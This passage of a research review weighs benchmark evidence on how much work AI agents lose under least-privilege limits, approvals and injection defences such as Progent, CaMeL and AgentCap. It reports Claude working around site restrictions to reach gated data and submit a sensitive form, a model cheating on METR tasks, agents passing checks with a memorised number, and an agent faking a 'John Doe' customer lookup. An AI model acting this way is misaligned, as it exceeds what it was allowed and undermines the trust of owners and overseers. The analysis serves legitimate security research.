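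Reading the details of a project in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service, is one such task. An agent can do it with BigQuery's own permission, which allows 286 operations in ten services, or with a general read-only permission, which allows 565 operations in 27 services. Despite its name, the read-only permission includes 61 operations that can change something, but the BigQuery permission includes 144. MiniScope usually compares permissions by counting their operations, so it would favour the BigQuery permission. An owner who worried more about damage than about leaks might prefer the read-only one.

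Xu found no single smallest grant for about 30% to 33% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, the interface to services such as Outlook and Teams, compared with 3.2% on Google's services. Xu built the tasks from the structure of the tables, so these figures don't measure how often the problem occurs in agents' real work. The difference between the companies suggests that the problem comes largely from how a vendor divides its permissions, and a vendor could reduce it by adding finer ones.

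Permissions that allow the same task can differ widely in how much they reach. To list and create one kind of access grant on Microsoft Graph, an agent can use a permission that reaches 355 parts of the system or one that reaches 11. Microsoft rates both at the highest of its four privilege levels. Benchmarks tend to avoid such cases. ToolPrivBench's reviewers, for example, threw out scenarios in which it was unclear which tool had more privilege. When Xu offered six leading models a mixture of grants, 99% of the time they chose one that gave no unneeded access. Yet in 22% of decisions, another option was at least as safe on all four of Xu's measures of risk and safer on at least one.

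This doesn't undermine the claim that small grants exist, but it means that the least privilege for a task sometimes can't be determined until the owner has said which risks matter most. It can also depend on the agent. Yan and colleagues, quoted by Xu, note that two agents may complete the same task by different routes and so need different files. A grant that fits one model exactly could therefore be too small for its replacement.

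Xu also tested whether an agent that acquires permissions one step at a time ends up with more than it would need if somebody had planned the whole job. In 23,448 artificial workflows of two to eight steps, each within a single Google service, an agent that always took the narrowest permission for its next step finished with the smallest grant for the whole workflow at least 98.8% of the time. An agent that always took the widest of the minimal choices exceeded that smallest grant in only 5.5% of cases. This favours the middle view, because it suggests that working without a forecast adds very little access. But the job required every step in these workflows, so there were no dead ends like those in the checkout outage.

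## How much work is lost when limits are enforced?

An owner may accept an imperfect grant if agents can still finish nearly all of their work under it. The most direct test is to give the same agents the same tasks with and without the limits. Two small tests described earlier found modest losses. Compared with unrestricted agents, the bug repair rate was about five percentage points lower under CapScope, and the task completion rate was about ten points lower under PORTICO.

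*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, August 2026) reports a much larger test, Boundary-Bench, which ran 12 agents on 89 command-line tasks under three levels of restriction. Under the strictest level, every agent completed fewer tasks and cost more to run, but most of the loss came from fewer than half of the tasks.

### Three levels of restriction

The tasks come from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a public benchmark of jobs such as recovering lost work in a code repository, building old software from source code and setting up a web server. Each agent is a model and a harness. The four Claude models ran in Claude Code, the three GPT-5.6 models in OpenAI's Codex, Grok 4.5 in xAI's Grok Build, and four open models in Terminus-2. Each agent attempted every task three times at each level, for 9,612 runs in all.

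- At the *open* level, the agent works as the machine's administrator, can write to any folder and can reach any internet address.
- At the *ordinary user* level, it loses its administrator rights and nothing else.
- At the *strict* level, it also can't write to the system folders, and it can reach only 205 listed internet domains.

The operating system enforces these limits on the agent and on every program the agent starts. The agent learns of a limit only from an ordinary error message, such as a refused connection or a notice that a folder is read-only.

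Davidovich and colleagues adapted their list of 205 domains from the default list for the web version of Claude Code. Their list covers code-hosting sites, package stores and the big cloud providers, and they deliberately did not fit it to the tasks. The benchmark's reference solutions, one for each task, use 30 domains in total. Only nine of these were on the list, and the researchers did not add the other 21.

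Someone could therefore write the strict grant without having seen any of the tasks. It is still broad, because the agent can run any program and read any file. The experiment tests whether a general-purpose grant like this is enough.

### What the limits cost

The table shows seven of the 12 agents. The last column is each agent's total cost divided by the number of tasks it completed.

| Agent | Success, open | Success, strict | Change in total cost | Change in cost per completed task |
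|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.9% | 74.2% | +29% | +46% |
| Grok 4.5 | 82.0% | 74.9% | +167% | +193% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 79.0% | 67.8% | +19% | +38% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 77.5% | 65.2% | +35% | +60% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.4% | 55.1% | +21% | +62% |
| Kimi K3 | 72.3% | 54.7% | +47% | +94% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.9% | 53.9% | +16% | +55% |

With limits enforced, success fell by 7.1 to 18.3 points across all 12 agents, and total cost rose by 16% to 167%. Grok 4.5 lost the least success, but its cost rose by far the most. GPT-5.6 Luna's cost rose the least, but its success fell by 18 points. Each agent had only three attempts per task, so small differences between agents mean little.

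Even Claude Fable 5, the most expensive agent, averaged only $3.56 a task at the open level and $4.22 at the strict level. If a task is worth hours of a skilled person's pay, the extra failures matter much more than the extra cost, because somebody has to notice each failure and redo the work.

The choice of harness can affect success more than the limits do. When Davidovich and colleagues moved GPT-5.6 Luna from Codex to Grok Build, the model's success rate at the open level fell from 71.9% to 34.5%, about twice the drop that the strict limits caused. An owner worried about lost work might gain more from a better harness than from looser limits.

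Most of the loss appeared when agents lost administrator rights. Average success was 73.7% at the open level, 61.4% at the ordinary user level and 59.4% at the strict level. Four agents did slightly better at the strict level than as ordinary users, though chance could explain that. The small difference between those two levels may understate the effect of the network list and the read-only folders, because an ordinary user already can't write to most system folders. The added limits also raised costs on the tasks they affected. Nobody tested the network list by itself.

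### Fifty tasks, thirty-two tasks and seven tasks

An agent may fail under limits because it copes badly with them or because they make the task impossible. To tell these apart, Davidovich and colleagues replayed every reference solution at the strict level. Fifty ran unchanged. For another 32 tasks, the reference solution failed, but the researchers wrote another that stayed within the limits. The remaining seven tasks had no permitted solution.

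| Tasks | Success, open | Success, strict |
|---|---|---|
| 50 whose reference solution ran unchanged | 73.8% | 71.8% |
| 32 that needed a new route | 70.3% | 54.5% |
| All 82 solvable tasks | 72.5% | 65.1% |

The two-point drop on the 50 tasks is too small to distinguish from chance. The 32 tasks account for 83.5% of the extra failures. Without limits, agents did about equally well on both groups, so difficulty doesn't explain the gap between them.

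All 82 tasks can be completed under the strict grant, but agents still lost 15.8 points on the 32 tasks where the permitted route differed from the usual one. An owner can therefore grant everything a task strictly needs and still lose work, because the agent has to find a route the grant allows.

In each of the seven impossible tasks, the limits forbid something the instructions require. Six tell the agent to put something in a folder that the strict level makes read-only, such as installing a program in `/usr/local/bin`. The seventh needs a file from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, which is not on the list. An owner who wrote a grant from the request could have foreseen this and added one folder or one address. These failures are evidence against using one grant for every job, and they give some support to the optimists, who would write a separate grant for each kind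 of task.

Before any agent starts work, an owner can also replay an old solution to see where limits will interfere with the job. This works only if somebody has done the job before, so it doesn't help with the checkout outage.

### Why agents seldom gave up

On the 82 solvable tasks, the limits turned successes into runs that ran out of time or ended with a wrong answer. Agents hardly ever stopped early, with or without limits.

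| Outcome | Open | Ordinary user | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 72.5% | 66.9% | 65.1% |
| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 14.5% | 16.4% |
| Wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.6% | 2.7% |

Davidovich and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna 100 times at the strict level on each of two tasks and read all 200 records to see what agents did instead of stopping. Almost all the added cost came from what the agent did after giving up on the blocked route, which was to build the missing tools from source code or find substitute data.

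One of the two tasks was to build CompCert, a C compiler. The success rate stayed at about 84%, but the limits raised the median cost to 2.9 times its original level. The other task involved Caffe, an older machine-learning library, and a standard set of images. Its median cost tripled, and its success rate fell from 90% to 29%. Failed runs cost about as much as successful ones.

Sometimes the agent did the work but left the result where other programs couldn't use it. In one task, agents had to install a statistics package and use it to estimate some averages. The usual download site wasn't on the list of allowed sites, so they tried others until they found an allowed one that had the package. Nearly every run got the averages right, but every run failed because the agents had installed the package in private folders, where a separate checking program couldn't find it. The researchers' own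 solution passed because it included a small program that directed other programs to the package.

Other failures came from scoring errors. One task asks for a working copy of SQLite, a database program, and the original check searched only the places where an administrator would install it. After the researchers corrected the check, success at the strict level rose from zero to 80.6%. The main results use the original checks, so they slightly overstate the loss. The check for the Hugging Face task was too lenient. It required only the expected number, not evidence of counting, and 13 runs passed by submitting that number, which the models may have memorised.

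About a third of the strict runs with complete records included at least one denial. Runs that hit the network limit recorded 10.5 network denials on average, and by a rough count 62% of all network denials were repeated attempts to reach an address that had already been blocked. Some of these were automatic, because package installers retry by themselves. Agents probably persisted partly because the denials didn't look like rules. A refused connection could be a temporary fault, so retrying is sensible. Denials that seemed final, such as the notice that a folder was read-only, led to no repeated attempts. Telling agents the limits at the start might therefore reduce wasted effort, but Boundary-Bench didn't test this.

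### What Boundary-Bench leaves open

The most important gap in Boundary-Bench is that it gives no evidence about agents that can see only part of what they might need. It limits what an agent can change and which addresses it can reach, but at every level the agent can read any file on the machine. This gap matters because the sceptics' case is largely about access to information, as in the checkout outage.

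The tasks are also short and self-contained. Each comes with its own sandbox and a check for the right answer, so the agent has no colleagues to ask and no live systems to break. The loss may be larger or smaller on longer work. All the results come from one benchmark, and all four researchers work at Accomplish AI, the company that paid for the runs. They have published the software, so others can repeat the test on newer models.

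Davidovich and colleagues measured how much work was lost under the limits, but not how much the limits improved safety. The allow-list includes GitHub and Amazon's cloud storage, where an attacker could also have an account. It would not have stopped the leak in the Invariant Labs demonstration, which went through GitHub. A list strict enough to prevent such leaks would probably block more work than this one did.

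### Office tasks and rules for single tool calls

Agents that handle email, calendars and payments usually work through a fixed set of tools, so their owners can write much more specific rules for them. The standard test is AgentDojo, which has 97 tasks in simulated banking, travel, messaging and office software. It measures how often the agent completes the user's task and how often it carries out instructions that an attacker has planted in the data it reads.

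The early results, from 2025, differed. In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) had a language model write an allow-list for each request, covering both the tools the agent could use and the values it could pass to them. A rule might let the agent send Slack messages, but only to Alice. The model revised the list as the agent learned more. Ordinary software checked each revision, applying changes that narrowed the agent's access immediately and requiring approval for changes that widened it. With GPT-4o as the agent, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and task completion stayed about the same.

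The experiment made it easier for agents to finish tasks by having a simulated approver accept every request for more access and by always allowing harmless read-only tools. Agents completed fewer tasks when the researchers allowed no revisions to the initial allow-list. When revisions were allowed, only 6% widened access, so a person approving those would have had few requests to review. These details favour the middle view over a grant that never changes.

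CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues, was stricter. The agent's plan can't depend on anything it finds while working, which protects the plan from planted instructions but also means the agent could not investigate the checkout outage. According to Davidovich and colleagues, completion fell by several points and the agent used 2.8 times as many tokens, the units of text that users pay for.

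*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) later tried to reproduce Progent's result and got a worse one. It ran Progent's published software on AgentDojo with GPT-4o and no attacks. The agent completed 68% of the tasks, compared with about 81% for an agent with no limits. The model that wrote the allow-lists often permitted only the values it could anticipate from the request, so the harness blocked legitimate calls that used other values. This is the prediction problem described in the previous section, and here it lowered task completion by about 13 percentage points.

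Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao built a rival system, AgentCap, so they had an interest in the comparison. AgentCap issues a short-lived token for one action at a time. Before a bank transfer, for example, it checks that the recipient's details came from a trusted source, such as the user's request, and not only from a document the agent read.

| Benchmark and model | Loss of completion, no attacks | Successful attacks, without and with AgentCap |
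|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 3.1 points | 45.6% and 5.1% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 7.2 points | 33.2% and 0% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 11.7 points | 23.2% and 8.6% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 5.9 points | 12.0% and 0% |

The measured losses are imprecise because each comes from a single run on few tasks. They are three and seven tasks out of 97 on AgentDojo, and six and three out of 51 on InjecAgent, a second benchmark of planted instructions. The researchers also wrote AgentCap's rules by hand from descriptions of the tasks, so an owner who had to write the rules without seeing the tasks would probably lose more work.

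### The loss depends on how many approvals people give

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues that the usual comparison is unfair to restricted agents. Earlier studies compared an unrestricted agent with a restricted one that had nobody available to approve actions that broke the rules. In practice, many products ask a person to approve each consequential action. A fair comparison gives both agents the same amount of human help.

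Their measure is the task completion rate with at most *k* approvals per task, or TCR@*k*. For *n* tasks,

TCR@*k* = (number of tasks completed with no more than *k* approvals) / *n*

TCR@0 is the share of tasks that an agent completes with no approvals from a person, and TCR@∞ is the share it completes with unlimited approvals. The earlier studies compared a restricted agent's TCR@0 with an unrestricted agent's TCR@∞.

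Kolluri and colleagues tested four agents on AgentDojo. The first needs approval for every consequential action. The other three use labels that mark data as trusted or untrusted and as private or public, and need approval only when an action would break a rule about those labels. The table gives the results with GPT-5.

| Agent | TCR@0 | TCR@1 | TCR@2 | TCR@∞ | Approvals used on completed tasks |
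|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval for every consequential action | 35.1% | 63.2% | 69.3% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Labels added | 43.4% | 66.2% | 69.4% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| FIDES, which also hides untrusted text from the planning model | 57.1% | 72.7% | 73.7% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| PRUDENTIA, which also tells the agent the rules | 72.7% | 79.5% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

Under the old method, FIDES appears to be 15 points behind, because it completes 57.1% of tasks without human approvals while the ordinary agent completes 72.3% with unlimited approvals. FIDES is 22 points ahead when neither agent gets any approvals, and still more than nine points ahead when both get one per task. The same rules can seem to greatly reduce or increase the work completed, depending on how much human attention the comparison allows.

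One approval raises the ordinary agent from 35.1% to 63.2%. A second adds about six points, and all further approvals together add three. For short office tasks, an owner therefore loses little by limiting the agent to one approval per task.

PRUDENTIA enforces the same rules as FIDES but describes them to the agent, which can then plan around them. With no approvals, it completed about as many tasks as the ordinary agent did with unlimited approvals. This suggests that agents lose less work when they know their limits, a question Boundary-Bench left open. PRUDENTIA can also prompt a person to vouch for a document. If an email contains a ten-item to-do list, one approval can then replace ten. However, a person who vouches for a poisoned email has in effect approved whatever it contains.

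The benefit depends on the model. With the older GPT-4o, PRUDENTIA completed 42.5% of tasks without approvals, fewer than FIDES. Even with unlimited approvals, it completed 61.4%, compared with 72.2% for the ordinary agent. With GPT-4o, it also cost roughly four to ten times as much per task as the agent that only added labels, although the total stayed below seven cents. Its designers had not yet tried to reduce the cost.

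All these figures assume that the person approves every action a successful run needs, and no real people took part. Real approvers get tired and let dangerous actions through, so an agent that needs 52 approvals is probably less safe than one that needs seven, even if both complete the same number of tasks.

Limits can also help agents finish more work when attackers are present. Kolluri and colleagues tested PRUDENTIA on WASP, a benchmark in which agents post comments and vote on simulated versions of GitLab and Reddit that contain planted instructions. With the model o4-mini, completion rose from 64.6% to 72.9% on GitLab and from 36.1% to 63.9% on Reddit, without any approvals. The ordinary agent often lost track of its task after reading the planted text, which PRUDENTIA hid from the planning model. These tasks suit such limits unusually well, because an agent can upvote a post without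 knowing what it says.

### When an agent works around a limit

Agents that keep looking for another route can also get past a limit that has gaps. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes unintended actions by Claude on real systems. For example, Claude submitted a sensitive form that it should not have, and reached data that a site had put behind a fee or an access token. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact and considered the behaviour much less serious than the security incidents it had reported in July and September.

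Most of the cases were what Anthropic calls persistence, according to a Korean-language summary of the report, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026). When Claude couldn't finish a task by the method it was given, it worked around the restriction instead of stopping. The report's examples can't show how often agents do this when they are refused.

The agents in Boundary-Bench were also persistent, but their persistence did no harm. Before every run, the researchers' software tried to break each restriction and cancelled the run if any restriction failed. An agent that kept trying could therefore only find a permitted route or waste time. Anthropic's cases show why an owner can't rely on an agent to stop at a restriction it could bypass.

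According to the Korean summary, Anthropic thinks some failures might not have happened if the tasks had specified the target, the permitted actions and the limits on network use. PRUDENTIA's results also suggest that clearer instructions help. But people give agents vague tasks every day, so Anthropic also relies on training and on classifiers.

Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for all its internal evaluations until it has checked its security and monitoring. In the meantime, any evaluation that needs the live web has to wait or use a substitute. Completion rates don't include the work lost when an owner stops trusting a limit and withdraws access altogether, even from tasks that had caused no trouble.

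## Do longer tasks suffer more, and does splitting them help?

Most of the tasks in Boundary-Bench and AgentDojo are short. Sceptics expect limited access to hurt performance more on long tasks, because each extra step is another chance that the agent will need something it wasn't given access to. Optimists reply that an owner can split long tasks into short ones.

### A small risk repeated 400 times

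Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a task has 400 steps, and that each step has a 0.5% chance of needing access the agent doesn't have. Call such a need a gap. If any gap ends the task, the agent finishes only when all 400 steps avoid one:

0.995^400 ≈ 0.13

The agent succeeds about 13% of the time, even though each step is 99.5% safe. With the same risk per step, a 40-step task would succeed about 82% of the time.

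The picture changes if the agent can get past most gaps, either by finding a permitted route or by asking for access. If it gets past nine in ten, the chance of a fatal gap is 0.05% per step:

0.9995^400 ≈ 0.82

Getting past nine in ten gaps therefore helps as much as making the task ten times shorter. Forecasting the agent's needs ten times better would help as much too, but that looks hard because Noyan's predictors often left out a permission.

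Both calculations assume that gaps occur independently, which is unlikely. At 0.5% per step, 100 such tasks contain about 200 gaps, and how those gaps are distributed across the tasks matters a great deal.

| Where the 200 gaps fall | Tasks completed if every gap is fatal | Tasks completed if the agent gets past nine in ten |
|---|---|---|
| At random across all 100 tasks | 13 | 82 |
| Ten in each of 20 tasks | 80 | 87 |

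When the gaps cluster, they cause a few tasks to fail and don't affect the rest. Boundary-Bench looks more like the second row, since 32 of its 82 solvable tasks accounted for most of the extra failures.

Clustering also makes the number of steps a poor guide to the risk. In the four-hundred-file task, for example, the agent either hits a gap in its access at the first file or never hits one. A long task is at risk when it keeps requiring new kinds of access, as an investigation does.

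### How long a task agents can finish

The best-known measurements of task length come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. Length means the time a human expert would need, and the agent is usually several times faster. METR has people and agents attempt the same tasks, then fits a curve relating each agent's success to the human times.

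METR published an update in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length doubles every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information. Models did much worse on new tasks that call for judgment. When models designed tests for AI systems, METR's staff found none of the tests useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

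An owner who wants to leave an agent unsupervised needs it to succeed more than half the time. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists 50% and 80% horizons for models released up to April 2026, some of which are shown below.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 6.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10.3 |
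| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 5.6 |

If every hour of work carried the same risk of failure, as the coin-toss assumption holds, the 50% horizon would be about 3.1 times the 80% horizon. The measured ratios are all higher, which suggests that success falls more slowly with length than a constant risk would predict. This is probably because agents fail some tasks whatever their length and have little trouble with others. For example, METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. These agents failed because they lacked ability, not access, but multiplying one average risk by the number of steps may be misleading for access failures too.

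The horizon estimates are rough. Only five of the 228 tasks in the test suite used until the latest update were 16 hours or longer. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that its horizon could be 11 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how one counts the cheating. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that plausible errors in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time by less than 10%.

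None of these figures measures how long an agent can work with narrow access. METR limits each run's tokens and time, but its method doesn't restrict the agent to the access a task requires. Its tasks are also self-contained, so their writers have already gathered what the agent will need into one place. For the checkout outage, someone would have picked out the relevant systems before the agent started.

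AI agents' time horizons appear to be much shorter on real work than on benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares OpenAI's and Google's published figures on their internal work with estimates of METR-style horizons for the same models. At 80% success, the estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam argues that the gap exists because real work is messier than a benchmark. Some of that mess may involve access, but the comparison can't separate access problems from vague goals or missing background knowledge.

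### What agents do after a refusal

In the 400-step example, success depended mostly on whether the agent could recover from a refusal. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured recovery in customer service using τ-bench, in which an agent talks to a simulated customer of an airline or online shop and changes records under written rules. For instance, the agent must check the customer's identity before changing a booking and may not make up an account number.

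They compared three designs:

- In the plain design, whatever the agent decides takes effect at once.
- In the second, a planner chooses the next move, an actor proposes an action, and a verifier accepts it or sends it back with a reason.
- The third is the same, except that the verifier also has the rules in its own instructions.

After three rejections in one turn, the software lets the last proposal through. Within each run, one model plays every role. Two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, attempted 165 tasks three times under each of the three designs, for 2,970 runs in total.

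The verifier caught as many as 94% of forbidden actions, but in most settings the agents successfully completed fewer than 5% of tasks without breaking a rule. They often completed a task by breaking one. In one run under the plain design, a customer didn't want to share personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The system accepted this, and the run counted as a success.

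Sah and colleagues summarise GPT-OSS-20B's recovery rate after a blocked action as 21% on the simpler airline tasks and near zero in the shop. The shop figure rests on only three safety rejections, and the model recovered from none of them. After what the paper classes as policy rejections, recovery ranged from 6% to 26% across models and settings.

These rates look less alarming beside the success rate of runs in which nothing went wrong.

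| What happened during the run | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No rejection and no tool error | 21.3% |
| A rejection only | 18.7% |
| A tool error only | 13.1% |
| Both | 7.7% |

The models failed nearly four times in five even when nothing blocked them, and a rejection alone was associated with a drop of less than three points in their success rate. A rejection and a tool error together were associated with a drop of almost 14 points, somewhat more than the sum of the separate drops. This gives the sceptics a little support, because both are more likely to occur in a long task. But the drop may instead reflect harder tasks, which may simply produce more of both.

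Giving agents more turns hardly helped. In a separate set of shop runs, doubling the limit from 15 turns to 30 raised success from 3.2% to 5.2%, and limits of up to 80 turns brought no further gain. Agents also seldom got stuck repeating a forbidden action, as over 95% of rejections were isolated. They tried something else after one refusal, but it usually didn't work.

The "tax" in the title is the extra computing. The designs with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as the plain one, largely because the planner and the verifier add their own messages to every turn. An owner who enforces access with file permissions avoids the extra computing, since the operating system checks each action without calling a model.

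The study is weak evidence about least privilege on long tasks. The models were small, the conversations were short, and the rules covered only the order in which the agent used its tools. The agent always had the tools it needed, whereas under least privilege it might not have permission to read a log it needs. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies of safety rules for agents and wrote that the finding rests on this one study and needs independent replication.

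### Cutting the task into pieces

Splitting a task doesn't by itself change the odds that the whole task succeeds. If an owner cuts the 400 steps into ten subtasks of 40, each subtask has an 82% chance of success, but the chance that all ten succeed is still 13%.

Splitting a task means that failures take less work to repair. If the owner can retry each failed subtask once, with the same chance of success as the first time, each 40-step subtask succeeds about 97% of the time and the whole job about 71% of the time. Retrying the undivided task once would only raise its chance of success from 13% to 25%.

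However, each subtask has a smaller grant than the whole job would, so gaps may become more common. If the risk doubles to 1% per step, the divided job succeeds only 31% of the time, not much better than 25%. Whether splitting long work helps depends heavily on how many gaps it creates.

A time horizon of a working week, as METR measures it, describes work that is hard to split. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand one-hour tasks, because anybody could share them out. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. Work that splits easily needs only short horizons, which agents passed some time ago.

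### Where teams of agents gain and lose

The most systematic comparison of single agents with teams comes from Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They ran nine models, all since superseded, on six benchmarks. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team, with the same tools, instructions and overall computing budget:

- *independent*, where agents work separately and the software joins up their answers;
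- *centralised*, where a coordinator hands out the work and checks what comes back;
- *decentralised*, where agents discuss the task with one another;
- *hybrid*, where agents have a coordinator and also talk among themselves.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Change relative to single agent, worst to best team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +57% to +81% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | 34.7% | −35% to +9% |
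| Common office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% | −11% to +6% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | 51.1% | −15% to −2% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% | −19% to +2% |
| Making items in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | −70% to −39% |

The financial questions were easy to split. One agent could read the news about a merger while another went through the company's filings and a third looked at the effect on its operations, and a coordinator combined their findings. In Minecraft, however, each step depends on the one before. A single agent made a stone wall in three moves by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting the wall. A team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, and it used its limited budget on messages about both.

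Across all the results, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents on average, but that average combines large gains and large losses. The software results matter most to an owner who wants to follow CapScope in separating the agent that reads untrusted text from the one that edits code. The best team fixed nearly as many bugs as a single agent, so dividing the work well may reduce performance only slightly on such tasks. But each configuration attempted only 20 tasks on the bug-fixing and command-line benchmarks, too few for a difference of a point or two to be meaningful.

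Kim and colleagues also proposed a rule of thumb that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. As models improve, a single agent reaches that rate on more tasks. Owners would then be splitting those tasks for security and getting somewhat worse results.

*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, October 2026) tested the rule on customer service, using a successor to τ-bench that adds a telecoms company. In the multi-agent team, only the coordinator could talk to the customer, only the database agent could call tools, and an adviser looked up the company's policy. Over about 7,950 simulated conversations with six mostly small models, the team did worse than a single agent by an average of 28 percentage points (95% confidence interval 12 to 44). It did worse by 13 and 22 points in the two cases where the rule predicted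 a gain. With no limit on tokens, the team at best matched the single agent, using 5.5 times as many tokens as the single agent usually used.

This design is closer to least privilege than the one used by Kim and colleagues, because the agents had different powers. The coordinator heard everything the customer said but couldn't touch the records. The database agent could change records only when ordered to, and the software blocked any change it attempted while carrying out an order to read. Yang and Shi could not measure any reduction in wrongful changes to the records. With the team of agents, running out of budget or doing nothing mostly replaced other kinds of failure.

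A flaw in the team's design explains some of the loss. Only the database agent had the tool descriptions, so the coordinator wrote orders without knowing exactly what information each tool required. The database agent carried out about three quarters of the ordered changes in a different form from what the coordinator had written. Yang and Shi anticipated this problem and built a fix, but they didn't rerun the full experiment with it. The 28-point loss was therefore measured on a team with a poorly informed coordinator, and a better division of labour might lose much less.

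### What the next agent doesn't know

The missing tool descriptions are a simple case of lost context, and they are easy to fix. An agent can read what a tool does without having permission to use it, so an owner can show every agent all the descriptions without letting any of them use more tools.

The difficulty is greater when the missing context is private data. Suppose a company changes how it stores customers' addresses, and the owner splits the job among three agents. One changes the database, and the other two update the checkout page and the program that prints shipping labels. Each can access only what it needs for its own part. The database's access log shows that a quarterly tax report also uses the old address field, but only the database agent can see that log, and nobody has asked it to look for other programs. All three agents finish and their tests pass, but the tax report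 breaks two months later.

A single agent doing the whole job might have noticed the report in the log and asked for permission to change it. When the job was divided, no agent asked, because the one that could see the problem wasn't responsible for it. The access limits never blocked an action, so a review of denials would not reveal that the agents had too little access.

The owner can fix this in two ways. One is to give every agent the log, which restores the context but lets three agents read a record of who uses the customer database. The other is to have the database agent write a summary for the others, which keeps the grants narrow but requires that agent to recognise that the tax report matters. Kim and colleagues describe the general problem as compressing the whole context into messages between agents, which always loses some information.

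A coordinator can collect the agents' summaries and spot what nobody is working on. In the financial tests, the centralised team did best, and its coordinator saw what all the other agents had found. Such a coordinator doesn't need permission to change anything, but it reads a large share of what a single agent would have read. Splitting a task can therefore limit write access more easily than read access.

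None of these experiments directly tests the optimists' central claim. CapScope gave its agents different permissions but tested them on small bugs. Yang and Shi gave their agents different roles but tested them in customer service conversations, with a coordinator that lacked the tool descriptions. Kim and colleagues gave every agent the same tools.

A direct test would use tasks that take a person days and run each one four ways: with one agent that has broad access, one agent that has narrow access, a team that has broad access, and a team in which each agent has its own narrow access. Comparing the two teams would show what is lost by narrowing access, and comparing the single agent and the team with broad access would show what is lost by splitting the work. The tasks would need to include some whose boundaries nobody could draw correctly at the start, because optimists and sceptics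 expect different results on those.

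## Does debugging need broad power to change things, or only broad reading?

Debugging a live system is the hardest case for narrowly limited access, because nobody knows at the start where the search will lead. The agent may need to read any part of the system, but it doesn't necessarily need to change anything while it investigates. If debugging is mostly reading, an owner could give the agent broad read access but tightly control its changes, which would answer much of the sceptics' objection.

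### Finding the cause, trying a fix and applying it

An incident is a failure in a system that people are using. Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) describe a simple one in *SREGym*, a benchmark of 90 incidents. One small service in a larger application lacks an environment variable, a setting it needs to send requests. Handling this incident takes three stages, which need different access.

| Stage | What the agent does | Access it needs |
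|---|---|---|
| Finding the cause | Compares logs, traffic records and settings across the services | Reading, in many places |
| Trying a fix | Sets the variable and checks whether requests get through | Changing one setting, in a copy or in part of the live system |
| Applying the fix | Makes the same change wherever the service runs | One named change to the live system |

As in the checkout outage, the agent needs its broadest access while it is only reading, and it can usually specify the change by the time it has to make it. An approver can judge a request to set one variable on one service far better than a request to repair the application.

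Clark and colleagues object to splitting incidents up this way, at least for scoring. They regard real work on failures as a single loop in which earlier evidence and actions shape later decisions, whereas an earlier benchmark, AIOpsLab, tests detection, location, diagnosis and repair separately. For example, an engineer might restart a service, see the errors return ten minutes later and conclude that its memory is filling up. The attempted fix is then also how the engineer found the cause.

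### What deployed agents may read

Amazon Web Services (AWS) released its incident agent, AWS DevOps Agent, for general use in March 2026 and has since renamed it AWS Ops Agent. When a customer turns it on through AWS's support service, AWS gives it read-only permissions across the services it may need to investigate. AWS advises customers who want tighter limits to still give the agent access to everything the application depends on, such as networks, databases and logs. It warns that an agent with too little access may miss causes outside its boundary.

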